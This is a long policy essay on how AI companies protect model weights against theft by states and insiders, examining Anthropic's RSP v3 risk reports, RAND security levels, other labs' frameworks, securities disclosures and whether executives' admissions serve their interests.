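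Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only in the recommendations, for models that could stand in for the few specialists able to design new biological weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones may take the lead.

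Anthropic promises that its own models will have protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For models that automate research, it promises "moonshot" projects to look for ways to achieve unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It can keep that promise by completing the projects, even if they don't find a way to achieve that security.

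Three conditional commitments remain. If Anthropic develops a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will follow something like the industry recommendations and delay its work if necessary. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is taking strong precautions, it will match or exceed those precautions, also delaying its work if necessary. If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. All three conditions depend on what Anthropic can learn about other companies' models or defences, and it warns that it will often lack this information.

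Even the recommended level may be too low for its purpose. Anthropic writes that a developer should show that no team, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. On RAND's scale, SL4 should stop a leading state's standard operations, but stopping its top-priority operations requires SL5. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic says the level needed would depend on which countries and companies had accepted common rules, since those that had would no longer need to be treated as threats to each other's weights. Such rules may make up part of the shortfall in security, but only if the most capable states accept them.

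In the same recommendations, Anthropic thinks a company with a model of this kind should be able to stop even employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from using it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic currently excludes these insiders, but it expects a safe industry to control them later.

### "Beyond what we've currently achieved"

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company issued the first, the February *Risk Report*, alongside the policy. In an appendix on the security of model weights, Anthropic lists the familiar exclusions and adds that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

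In 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that states were out of scope because they would gain little from the model. In 2026 it instead acknowledged a shortfall, writing in an appendix on page 101 that it could not yet defend against them. The word "investments" in that statement leaves some doubt about whether Anthropic had not yet spent enough on known defences or nobody yet knew how to build adequate ones.

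Anthropic could admit this and still rate the overall risks as low. For weapons of known types, it is mainly worried about individuals and small groups with few resources, and ASL-3 should keep them from getting the weights. For new types of weapon, it worries about better-funded teams with experts. There it relied mainly on its judgment that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet help such teams enough. As models improve, that judgment becomes less reassuring and the gap in weight security matters more.

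The appendix describes ten controls, including a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, so the exclusion of insiders does not mean that Anthropic ignores them. The wording is cautious throughout. The company says that it "attempts to implement" layered defences, and that limits on outgoing data make a large theft slower and easier to notice, but it does not say that they prevent one. It withheld part of the entry on second approvals and all of a neighbouring appendix, citing public safety.

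The public cannot read the withheld parts, but since July 2026 the policy has required Anthropic to share the complete text with at least 200 employees. Before that, all ordinary staff were entitled to it, but the company decided that some of the information was too sensitive. An executive would take a bigger risk by understating a weakness in this document than on a podcast, because colleagues who knew better would read it and could report the understatement.

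### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Most press coverage focused on an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for programming and producing data, and the company had no plans to sell it. Anthropic still needs to guard the model's weights even if customers can't use it.

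According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report's security appendix said that Anthropic still aimed its protections at criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic now added that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop attackers in those last two groups.

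Anthropic knows its own defences but sees little of its competitors', so its statement about them deserves less weight. The statement does fit RAND's 2024 view of SL5 and the Financial Times' ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI, though it is also convenient for Anthropic, because a weakness that every company shares reflects less badly on any one of them.

According to the blogger, Anthropic gave three reasons to expect the problem to get harder: it keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, their security varies in quality, and each addition gives an attacker more places to try. Habryka's complaint rested on a similar premise, that a company's weights are only as safe as the data centres that hold them.

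Anthropic also expects AI models to improve faster than companies' defences. An attacker of a given size can then do more each year, and groups that ASL-3 could once stop may become too strong for it. More organisations could therefore match the list of attackers that ASL-3 is not meant to stop, even if the list stays the same.

The remaining reason is that a company's success against distillation can give attackers more reason to steal its model's weights. Anthropic has been introducing stricter identity checks on customers and defences against distillation. These make it more expensive for someone who wants to use the model without its safeguards to pose as a customer, but no more expensive to steal the weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that fake accounts used to cost an attacker $1 million and now cost $20 million, while a theft costs $10 million. An attacker who used to open accounts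 will now consider a break-in.

Anthropic again listed ten controls. It attached caveats to six of them, but withheld those caveats from the public version and did not say which controls they applied to. In February, readers could see that it had withheld something about one control. The increase may mean that Anthropic had found more weaknesses, or just that it had become more careful about publishing them.

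The blogger gave Anthropic credit for stating that theft by states was out of scope "rather than papering over it". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company's openness in general but called leaving states out of scope "No good." He thought it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2. These judgments are compatible, since a company can describe a weakness honestly and still be wrong to accept it.

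### What the other companies' frameworks cover

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta have also published frameworks, and the 2025 versions handled attackers quite differently. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels. In February 2025 it recommended security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets, which is a lower bar than ASL-3 set for a comparable weapons danger. Google DeepMind presented the levels as advice to the whole industry and tied its own conduct to what other companies did, as Anthropic would a year later.

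In its August 2025 framework, xAI briefly claimed that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its most important model information. It did not mention states, so it implied much the same exclusion that Anthropic stated explicitly.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 described types of control, such as restricted access and layered defences, but did not specify how capable an attacker they should stop. OpenAI had no security standard yet for models in its most dangerous category, and said it would halt further development of any such model until it had one. In February 2025, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta thereby conceded that cost may limit protection, but readers cannot tell from its wording which attackers would get through.

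Anthropic's policy is easier to criticise than OpenAI's or Meta's because it names the attackers Anthropic does not claim to stop. Habryka could accuse the company of breaking its policy only because it had listed corporate spies as a group it would keep out. Critics would find it much harder to challenge a framework that lists only controls, however strong or weak the company's security is.

### Risk factors and securities law

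In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 registration statement for a possible sale of shares to the public. Companies write the "Risk Factors" section of a registration statement under different incentives from those behind a safety policy.

American law requires a company to tell prospective investors about the important risks of buying its shares. Buyers can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement contains a significant falsehood or omits a significant fact that investors needed to avoid being misled, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Disclosing a risk does the company little harm by comparison, and investors who have read a clear warning will find it hard to argue later that they were not told.

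A company has good reason to list in its securities filings every danger its lawyers can think of. Almost any technology company can truthfully write that hackers, including some with state backing, may get past its defences. This warning in an AI company's filing is weak evidence about that company, because it would probably appear whether the security was good or poor. Investors know this and tend to discount the warning, which is partly why including it does the company so little harm.

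The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, discourages generic warnings. It asks companies to explain how each risk affects them in particular, and to put risks that could apply to any business at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". A warning's position is therefore a first clue to how specific it is, but a more useful test is whether a competitor could copy it unchanged into its own filing. Any company could write "Attackers may attempt to access our systems", whereas a statement that the company does not claim to withstand a state that targets it, or that it had caught people applying for jobs under false identities, is specific to the company that makes it.

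In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, reasoning that a warning about something that might happen can mislead people if it already has. Google had discovered in March 2018 that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The same court took a similar view in 2023 of Facebook's warnings about misuse of data, which the company issued after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal and then dismissed it without a ruling.

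These cases bear on Amodei's remark that thieves "may be succeeding". He could say that to an audience in 2025 without much legal risk, but a company that knew of a serious theft and told investors only that one *could* occur would risk a lawsuit. If an AI company's filing mentions theft only as a possibility, that is some evidence that its management knows of no theft large enough to matter to investors. It is not evidence about thefts that the company has failed to notice.

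Since late 2023, companies whose shares already trade publicly, such as Alphabet and Meta, have also had to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US attorney general can delay the report if publishing it would endanger national security or public safety. A foreign state's theft of a leading model might well qualify for such a delay.

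Securities filings also cover risks that the safety policies leave out. Anthropic's safety policy is about catastrophes, and its security standard is about protecting model weights. A rival that quietly learned how to train a better model at half the cost might not cause a catastrophe, but it could badly hurt shareholders. A company that depends on secret methods therefore has to consider whether to list that danger among its risk factors.

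## Two views of the weakness: companies cannot fix it, or will not

Anthropic admits that it cannot yet defend its models against the most capable states. This may be because no company can stop such a state on its own, however much it spends, or because the companies could have done much more but put speed first. People on both sides agree that a determined state could probably steal a leading model today, and some think both explanations are partly right.

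### Why a company may be unable to stop a state alone

An attacker needs only one open route to the weights, so a defender has to block them all. RAND's study lists 38 routes, which *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, describes as meaningfully distinct. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. If a company blocked each route with 99 per cent reliability, an invented figure, and the routes were independent, an attacker who tried all 38 would still have about a one in three chance of getting through.

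States can also use methods that are too expensive for most criminals. They can stockpile zero-days, recruit or plant staff, and tamper with hardware before it reaches the company. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to look for places along AI hardware's shipping routes where someone could tamper with it. He also lists attacks that read secrets from the signals machines give off.

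Many of these routes run through other organisations. Jeffrey Ladish, head of the non-profit Palisade Research, worked on Anthropic's security until 2022. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), he used the F-35 fighter as an example. He said that the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property and badly wanted to keep it secret, but that Chinese hackers got into some of the less secure companies working on it and used that access to reach others. An AI company similarly depends on chipmakers, cloud providers and free-software developers, whose security it can't run.

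Ladish added that a company would struggle even to find out whether it had reached SL5, RAND's highest security level. Companies usually test their defences by hiring people to break in, but those testers can't legally do everything a state might, such as threatening employees or corrupting another firm's software. Employment law also limits how closely a company can investigate job applicants.

RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5, the highest of its five security levels, was "currently not possible" and that implementing all its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Anthropic (2026) quoted both phrases when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. RAND's conclusions are good evidence that no company could stop a top-priority state operation at the time, but they concern only SL5.

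Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, makes the fullest case that companies cannot fix the weakness in time. He writes in a personal essay, Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building, within two years, models that the old policy would have required them to protect from state-backed theft. He saw no "plausible path" to that protection in time unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for instance by offering models only in very limited settings.

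Karnofsky writes that if the best-resourced states made the weights a top target, the necessary measures would seem "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". This concedes something to the critics, because a company can choose to move more slowly. His argument is therefore partly about what Anthropic should be willing to give up, as well as what it can do. War on the Rocks (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch between security and speed. It argued that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models advance in months, so every day of delay leaves more research exposed.

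### The argument for acting only if rivals do

Karnofsky's case against pausing and the new policy are both based on competition. Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do together. If one stops to improve its safeguards while the rest carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research, so the world might end up less safe. Anthropic concludes that it should commit unconditionally only to what it expects to do regardless of what its rivals do. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind took a similar position in its own framework a year earlier.

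The argument applies best to theft when several companies have equally good models. A state needs to steal only one, so securing one company does not keep such a model from the state if two others are easy to rob. The argument applies less well when one company is clearly ahead, because a thief has no equal model to steal elsewhere and a successful theft would erase the lead that the company had tried to protect by not pausing.

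A leading company therefore has a selfish reason to pay for security, but Nevo doubts it is strong enough, because the company would suffer only a fraction of the harm. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not change. Nevo also accepts that a company will lose ground to its rivals if it invests heavily in security and they do not. Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons". Both men support Anthropic's premise about competition, but they conclude that the government should change the incentives.

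Karnofsky thinks the problem is harder than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would prefer that everyone slow down but fears being the only one to do so, so a promise to slow down if the others do can help. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If he is right, a conditional promise will not persuade those companies, and only regulation can make them slow down.

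Karnofsky also expects that a company pausing alone today would look "deluded and over-alarmist", because the evidence that current models are dangerous is still ambiguous. Rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He can imagine future circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he doesn't think anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

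In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader replied that caution is not a permanent trait of a company, and that a developer stops being cautious when it moves as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless rival. This objection weakens the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers, though Anthropic could still be doing more safety research than whoever would replace it. Another reader doubted that a company could persuade others to adopt standards it did not follow, and compared this to a non-vegan preaching veganism.

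*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, examines how much Anthropic had really changed. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause, which means that its promises were always conditional in principle. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, it could also do so if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

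Under its old policy, Anthropic started with a high standard, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. Under the new policy, it starts with a lower standard, which it may raise depending on what competitors do. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what they are doing, because the weaker requirement now applies by default instead of the stronger one.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an open admission to a promise that the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an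 excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

Karnofsky himself agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies." If acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, that is an argument for making all of them act.

### The case that companies chose speed

Anne Neuberger also wants the law to make companies do more, but she puts more of the blame on them. A former US deputy national security adviser, she earlier led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, so she knows the problem from the attacker's side. In December 2026, after security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic as vulnerable to state hackers, she said that the companies "could do a lot more" and should "frankly be required to" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed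 Hackers*, citing the Financial Times). According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, she also saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risk and what they spend on cybersecurity.

Neither account gives a figure for that spending or for what Neuberger would consider enough, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Even a proven mismatch would show only that the companies had not tried as hard as their warnings imply, not that trying harder would keep a top state out.

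Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access. These measures don't require a scientific breakthrough, but they could slow the development of new models, which gives companies a reason to put them off.

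Some former employees told researchers that poor controls at many leading companies originally came from "a cultural bias towards speed over security", according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The researchers found that security had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still far too weak to withstand an attack by a state.

Ladish is the most hopeful about what effort could achieve. In his talk he called the problem "one of the most tractable" in AI safety, because solving it requires no new fundamental science. Other engineers have worked out how to write secure code and build secure hardware. Modern phones, for example, have a separate security chip that stays protected even if an attacker takes over the rest of the phone. AI companies could develop something similar to guard their weights.

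He also gave examples of effort producing results. Microsoft, Google and Apple had made ordinary computers much safer since 2000. He thought that back then, half his audience would have had a recently infected computer. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024.

Yet Ladish told the same audience that attackers had kept pace, and that advanced states could still break into almost any target if they were willing to commit the resources. He thought companies would not reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. His talk suggests that companies could get well beyond level two or three, where he placed most of them, largely with existing methods. It does not show that they could stop every state if they tried.

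Timing makes the two explanations harder to separate, because a company that puts off long projects can later say, truthfully, that it has no time left to complete them. RAND wrote in 2024 that, if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would need investments "starting today". Ladish said RAND thought the research for SL5 might take up to five years. On that estimate, work begun in 2026 might not finish until 2031.

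Karnofsky's account gives this suspicion some support. He writes that Anthropic had worked on ASL-3 with an urgency that was missing when it turned to the next tier. The company could try long shots, or improve gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He takes the lack of urgency as a sign that the goal was unrealistic, since people work hardest towards targets they can reach. A critic could equally conclude that Anthropic did not try very hard once the work became difficult.

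Another of his defences is that protecting weights may not be the best use of a security team's time. He worries that Anthropic's focus on weights, and especially on limiting outgoing data, led it to neglect duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. This is a reasonable point about priorities, but it is different from saying the company could not have done more.

### From "SL5 is impossible" to "SL4 can wait"

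Anthropic used RAND's conclusion about SL5 as "one illustration" of why it could not keep its old promises about future models. But the protection it now only recommends is roughly SL4, which a company may be able to reach even though nobody can yet reach SL5. Ladish thought existing incentives might be enough to get some companies to SL4. Thiergart estimated that a few of the most advanced companies might already be starting on SL4 measures.

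Anthropic wrote that the old requirements "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". That wording could also describe a company that is able to meet the requirements alone but would sacrifice too much by doing so. Anthropic has not said that SL4 is unnecessary or technically impossible.

Some of the confusion comes from the old policy, which required protection against "state-level adversaries" without specifying how determined those states would be. If Anthropic meant a state's top-priority operations, it was promising SL5, and RAND's conclusion applies. Williams and Freund read the requirement as SL4, which RAND's conclusion does not cover. Karnofsky begins with protection against state-backed programmes in general, but when he explains why a sprint would not work, he describes the best-resourced states going after a top target, which is SL5. A reader who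 misses this change could conclude that a company has no useful option between its present security and a pause of several years.

SL4 would have some value even if companies could not reach SL5. A state would need to mount a top-priority operation to defeat SL4. Even the most capable states can do this for only a few targets, and less capable states cannot do it at all.

Ladish expects the leading AI companies to be among those few targets, so he thinks they need SL5. If he is right, SL4 would make theft slower and more expensive without reliably preventing it. A delay could still matter a lot to someone like Amodei, who wants to protect an American lead for about two years.

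### What the protection would cost, and who would pay

The published estimates are rough and mostly concern SL5.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | ASL-3 safeguards, already in use | "Reasonable costs" to the company |
| Karnofsky, 2026 | Protection from state-backed attacks within two years | A pause, potentially for years, or something with a similar effect |
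| Ladish, 2024 | SL5 at one company | About a third of its AI budget |
| RAND, cited by Ladish | Research needed for SL5 | As long as five years |
| Nevo | Full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars |

Ladish stressed that his figure was a guess. For a company that spends $30 billion a year on AI, his figure would mean $10 billion a year for security. Nevo's figure is for building facilities that the government would own, so it isn't directly comparable to one company's annual budget.

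None of these sources gives a separate cost for SL4, although much of the disagreement depends on it. If SL4 cost a few per cent of a company's budget and delayed its models by a few weeks, competition would be a poor excuse for going without it. If it cost a third of the budget and delayed them by a year, Anthropic's refusal to act alone would be much easier to defend.

The loss of speed may also be smaller than Karnofsky fears. Thiergart and her colleagues designed the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to be "productivity-optimised", meaning it should get in researchers' way as little as possible. But they published its first version only in May 2026, so it is too early to know how much following it would slow a company down.

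Neuberger would make the companies pay, by requiring them to do more. Karnofsky wants companies to reduce risk as much as they can for each "unit of business pain", and fears that demanding more from one company alone would provoke a backlash. Nevo wants public money for the most secure data centres, because he thinks nobody is likely to build them without government support. He also proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them, which would not in itself slow AI progress. Anthropic's promised "moonshot" security projects follow a similar idea on a smaller scale.

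Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its published safety goals, which include security. Anthropic could do this without waiting for its rivals or the government, and Williams and Freund expect it to cost relatively little. If Anthropic published the amount it had set aside for security, outsiders could begin to test Neuberger's charge that the companies' spending does not match their warnings.

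## The view that the admissions serve the speakers' interests

Critics who say the companies could do more and defenders who say they can't agree that the companies are describing a real weakness. Other critics ask what the speakers gain by describing it. An executive who says that spies are stealing from his industry is often also asking a government for something, and his customers and investors hear what he says too.

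### How far to trust an interested speaker

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Listeners can still learn from it when they and the speaker want the same thing. When their aims differ, the speaker has a reason to distort the truth, and sensible listeners allow for that.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information still gets through. In their simplest model, applied here, suppose the severity of a security weakness can be anywhere from 0 (trivial) to 1 (disastrous), with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The government wants its response to match the severity, but the company wants a response 0.1 higher because it benefits from extra help.

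If the government believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to each one, so exact figures are worthless. Two rough messages can still be informative: "minor" for a weakness below 0.3 and "serious" for one above it. A government that hears "minor" responds at 0.15, the average of that range, and one that hears "serious" responds at 0.65. A company whose weakness is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, and every other company does best by sending the honest message. The government learns something, but "serious" covers everything from moderate to disastrous. If the company wants a response at least 0.25 higher than the facts justify, nothing it says is informative.

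A statement against interest is much more convincing. American courts generally exclude second-hand reports of what someone said outside court. If the speaker can't testify, they make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. In 1994 the Supreme Court limited this exception to the damaging parts of a longer statement, since people who confess often mix in claims that help them.

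An executive's remarks can be split up in the same way. In March 2025, Amodei said that thieves "may be succeeding", which could worry an investor. He then asked for a benefit by saying that companies needed more help from the government. The admission doesn't make the request more credible.

### What an admission can cost and what it can win

Whether an admission really is against a company's interest depends on the balance between its costs and its gains.

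| Effect on the company | How an admission could cause it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: customers leave | They fear that whoever can take the model can also read their data | They stay if they think every rival is as exposed |
| Cost: investors pay less | A thief could wipe out the lead they are paying for | Many already assume some risk of theft |
| Cost: liability | After a theft, people who sue can show that managers knew of the weakness | Accurate disclosure also helps the defence |
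| Cost: attackers take an interest | They learn that an attempt might work | State services probably know this already |
| Gain: export controls | Officials worry more about what China might obtain | Chipmakers lose sales and lobby against the controls |
| Gain: help from the state | The government takes on part of the defence | Help may come with supervision |
| Gain: rules that burden rivals | Lawmakers impose standards that a large, careful company already meets | The company has to obey them too |
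| Gain: legal cover | Investors who heard a warning can't easily say that nobody told them | It does not cover a theft the company already knew about |
| Gain: a name for candour | Recruits and officials trust the company more | It fades if the company leaves the weakness alone |
| Gain: a product that sounds precious | People assume that spies want only valuable things | Investors may ask how long the value will last |

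Admitting to weak security does most of its harm when a company says it is weaker than its competitors, while several of the benefits go to the whole American industry. An executive can therefore limit the harm by talking about the industry in general, as Amodei did in March 2025 when he spoke of spying on "companies like Anthropic".

He has also described how a reputation for good behaviour can put pressure on rivals. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if one company looks much more responsible than the rest, regulators have an incentive to go after the others. He meant this as a way to raise standards without a law, but a competitor might well see it as a threat.

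### The requests that came with the warnings

Amodei's request for help against spies in March 2025 was the last of his three security requests, after chip export controls and government testing of models. He gave far more weight to export controls, which he told the Council on Foreign Relations were the most important policy in any field for American national security.

The written version, which Anthropic (2025) sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March, makes the same three requests in a slightly different order. Testing comes first, export controls second and the protection of AI companies third. In the part on protection, Anthropic argues that AI systems worth billions of dollars attract thieves, and that the theft of one leading model could badly damage the export controls, because the thief would get what the withheld chips would have produced. Anthropic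 doesn't mention $100 million secrets or suspected thefts there, or say that it would be unable to stop a state.

Anthropic also writes that export controls make its models more tempting to steal, because the models are products of computing power that some countries cannot buy. If so, the export controls it requests increase its need for the security measures it also requests.

Anthropic's submission contains eight requests on protecting AI companies. The company wanted channels for sharing threat intelligence with American spy agencies, joint monitoring of what foreign developers could do, and a higher priority for intelligence on those developers. It asked for faster security clearances, federal security standards for AI computing clusters, and technical standards for confidential computing. It also wanted a study of how to secure highly autonomous models, and purchasing rules that would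 reward well-protected suppliers.

Little of this would make Anthropic money directly. The standards would probably cost it something to meet, and the purchasing rules would help it only if its security was good. Its commercial interest is much plainer elsewhere in the submission, where it urges the government to find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work. The theft warning is probably most valuable to Anthropic as support for export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. The White House published its AI plan that July, and Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its submission.

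OpenAI sent its proposals a week after Anthropic, signed by Chris Lehane, its vice-president of global affairs. Lehane (2025) mentions economic espionage by China only as an example of the threats on which companies should receive classified intelligence. Sharing this intelligence would be part of a voluntary partnership in which companies would help the government understand and test their models. In return, they would get easier routes to government contracts, protection from liability, and exemption from state laws on "frontier model security".

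Lehane's example of such a law is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. One provision would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorised access. OpenAI was therefore asking Washington for help against spies while seeking relief from a kind of law that would have required it to guard against them. It said it needed this relief because hundreds of different state bills would slow American companies down. That is a reasonable complaint, but OpenAI proposed to replace the bills with a voluntary scheme.

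Lehane asked for help against spies, and for more legal relief than Anthropic did, without saying that OpenAI was unable to keep a state out. A company evidently doesn't need to admit a weakness to make such requests, so the requests alone can't explain why Amodei admitted one.

### Zuckerberg's argument from easy theft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the ease of stealing models as a reason to publish them. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, with a largest version of 405 billion parameters, he wrote an open letter explaining why anyone could download it. Much of the letter describes practical benefits, such as letting developers adapt a model to their needs, run it on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. Zuckerberg recalled that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want another company to restrict Meta's AI work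 in the same way. He added that Meta, unlike the makers of closed models, did not rely on selling access to its models for its income.

Zuckerberg then answered people who wanted to keep models closed so that China could not get them. He predicted that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies", in a passage that Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, quotes in an essay for ChinaTalk. Zuckerberg reasoned that America's adversaries are very good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies operate in ways that do little to stop someone taking one. He thought that if every American developer kept its models closed, the best ones would be available only to a few big companies and to hostile states that stole them, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without. He also feared that America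 would innovate more slowly and might lose its lead.

He concluded that the United States should build a strong open ecosystem and have its leading companies work closely with the government and its allies. He thought this would let them remain the first movers, even though they could not keep their methods secret for ever.

The largest Llama 3.1 model would fit on a one-terabyte thumb drive, since it takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An insider who carried the drive out would avoid any cap on data leaving over the network, but he would still need a machine that let him copy the file. Zuckerberg made no exception for Meta when he described technology companies' security, so his remark was also an admission, but it did him very little harm because Meta was giving the model away.

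Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published an article on AI and national power the same month. According to Chavez, Altman thought America and its allies could still protect their AI infrastructure from Chinese hackers, while Zuckerberg assumed the hackers were already inside. Chavez attributes this difference to "reasonably straightforward business reasons". OpenAI earns its money from its models, so it has to protect them. Meta mainly uses AI in its own products and does not want AI suppliers to become powerful enough to threaten its advertising business.

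Amodei and Zuckerberg started from much the same premise, that a capable state can steal a company's model, and each reached the conclusion that suited his business. The premise establishes neither conclusion without further assumptions, which readers can judge whatever they think of the two men's motives.

Zuckerberg has to assume that better defences would achieve little, and that publishing a model gives little to anyone who couldn't have stolen it. The second assumption is harder to defend, because a criminal gang that couldn't break into Anthropic can still download an open model. According to Chavez, Zuckerberg's answer was that large institutions have much more computing power than small attackers, so they can keep their advantage when both use the same models. That may be true of hacking, where defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws, but it is much less obvious for biological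 weapons.

Amodei has to assume that defences can work well enough to be worth the effort. He told ChinaTalk that keeping states away from the best models for two years was possible with help. He also said that he did not want China to get a very powerful model, whether through theft or release, and that a less powerful one did not worry him either way.

### Meta's policy now

Meta has become more selective about which models it opens since 2024. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company might have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Fortune (2026) judged the model even more proprietary than those its rivals sold, though Meta hoped to open later versions.

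Meta began releasing open models again in August. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published by Meta, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that on the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out a few weeks later, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights.

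In mid-October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training and said that it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Meta's policy is now to publish some models and keep others closed. Its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them, under a structure that Zuckerberg announced in the August essay.

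Zuckerberg doesn't repeat the argument about theft in the 2026 essay. He supports export controls on chips, and writes that rivals copy innovations within months but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". By his 2024 reasoning, keeping Muse Spark closed would have denied it to universities and start-ups while foreign spies stole it anyway. Meta still kept it closed, so the ease of theft can't have decided that choice. He may have come to see greater risks in publishing models, or Meta may have had commercial reasons. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that companies that begin with open weights often stop when they need to make a profit.

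### The accusations and the replies

Most accusations of self-interest are about warnings that AI or open models are dangerous, not about statements that a company's own security is weak. Critics can easily extend these accusations to the statements about security, since the same people give both kinds of warning and often ask for the same policies.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei replied that summer that he had never said anything like that. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to its own advantage.

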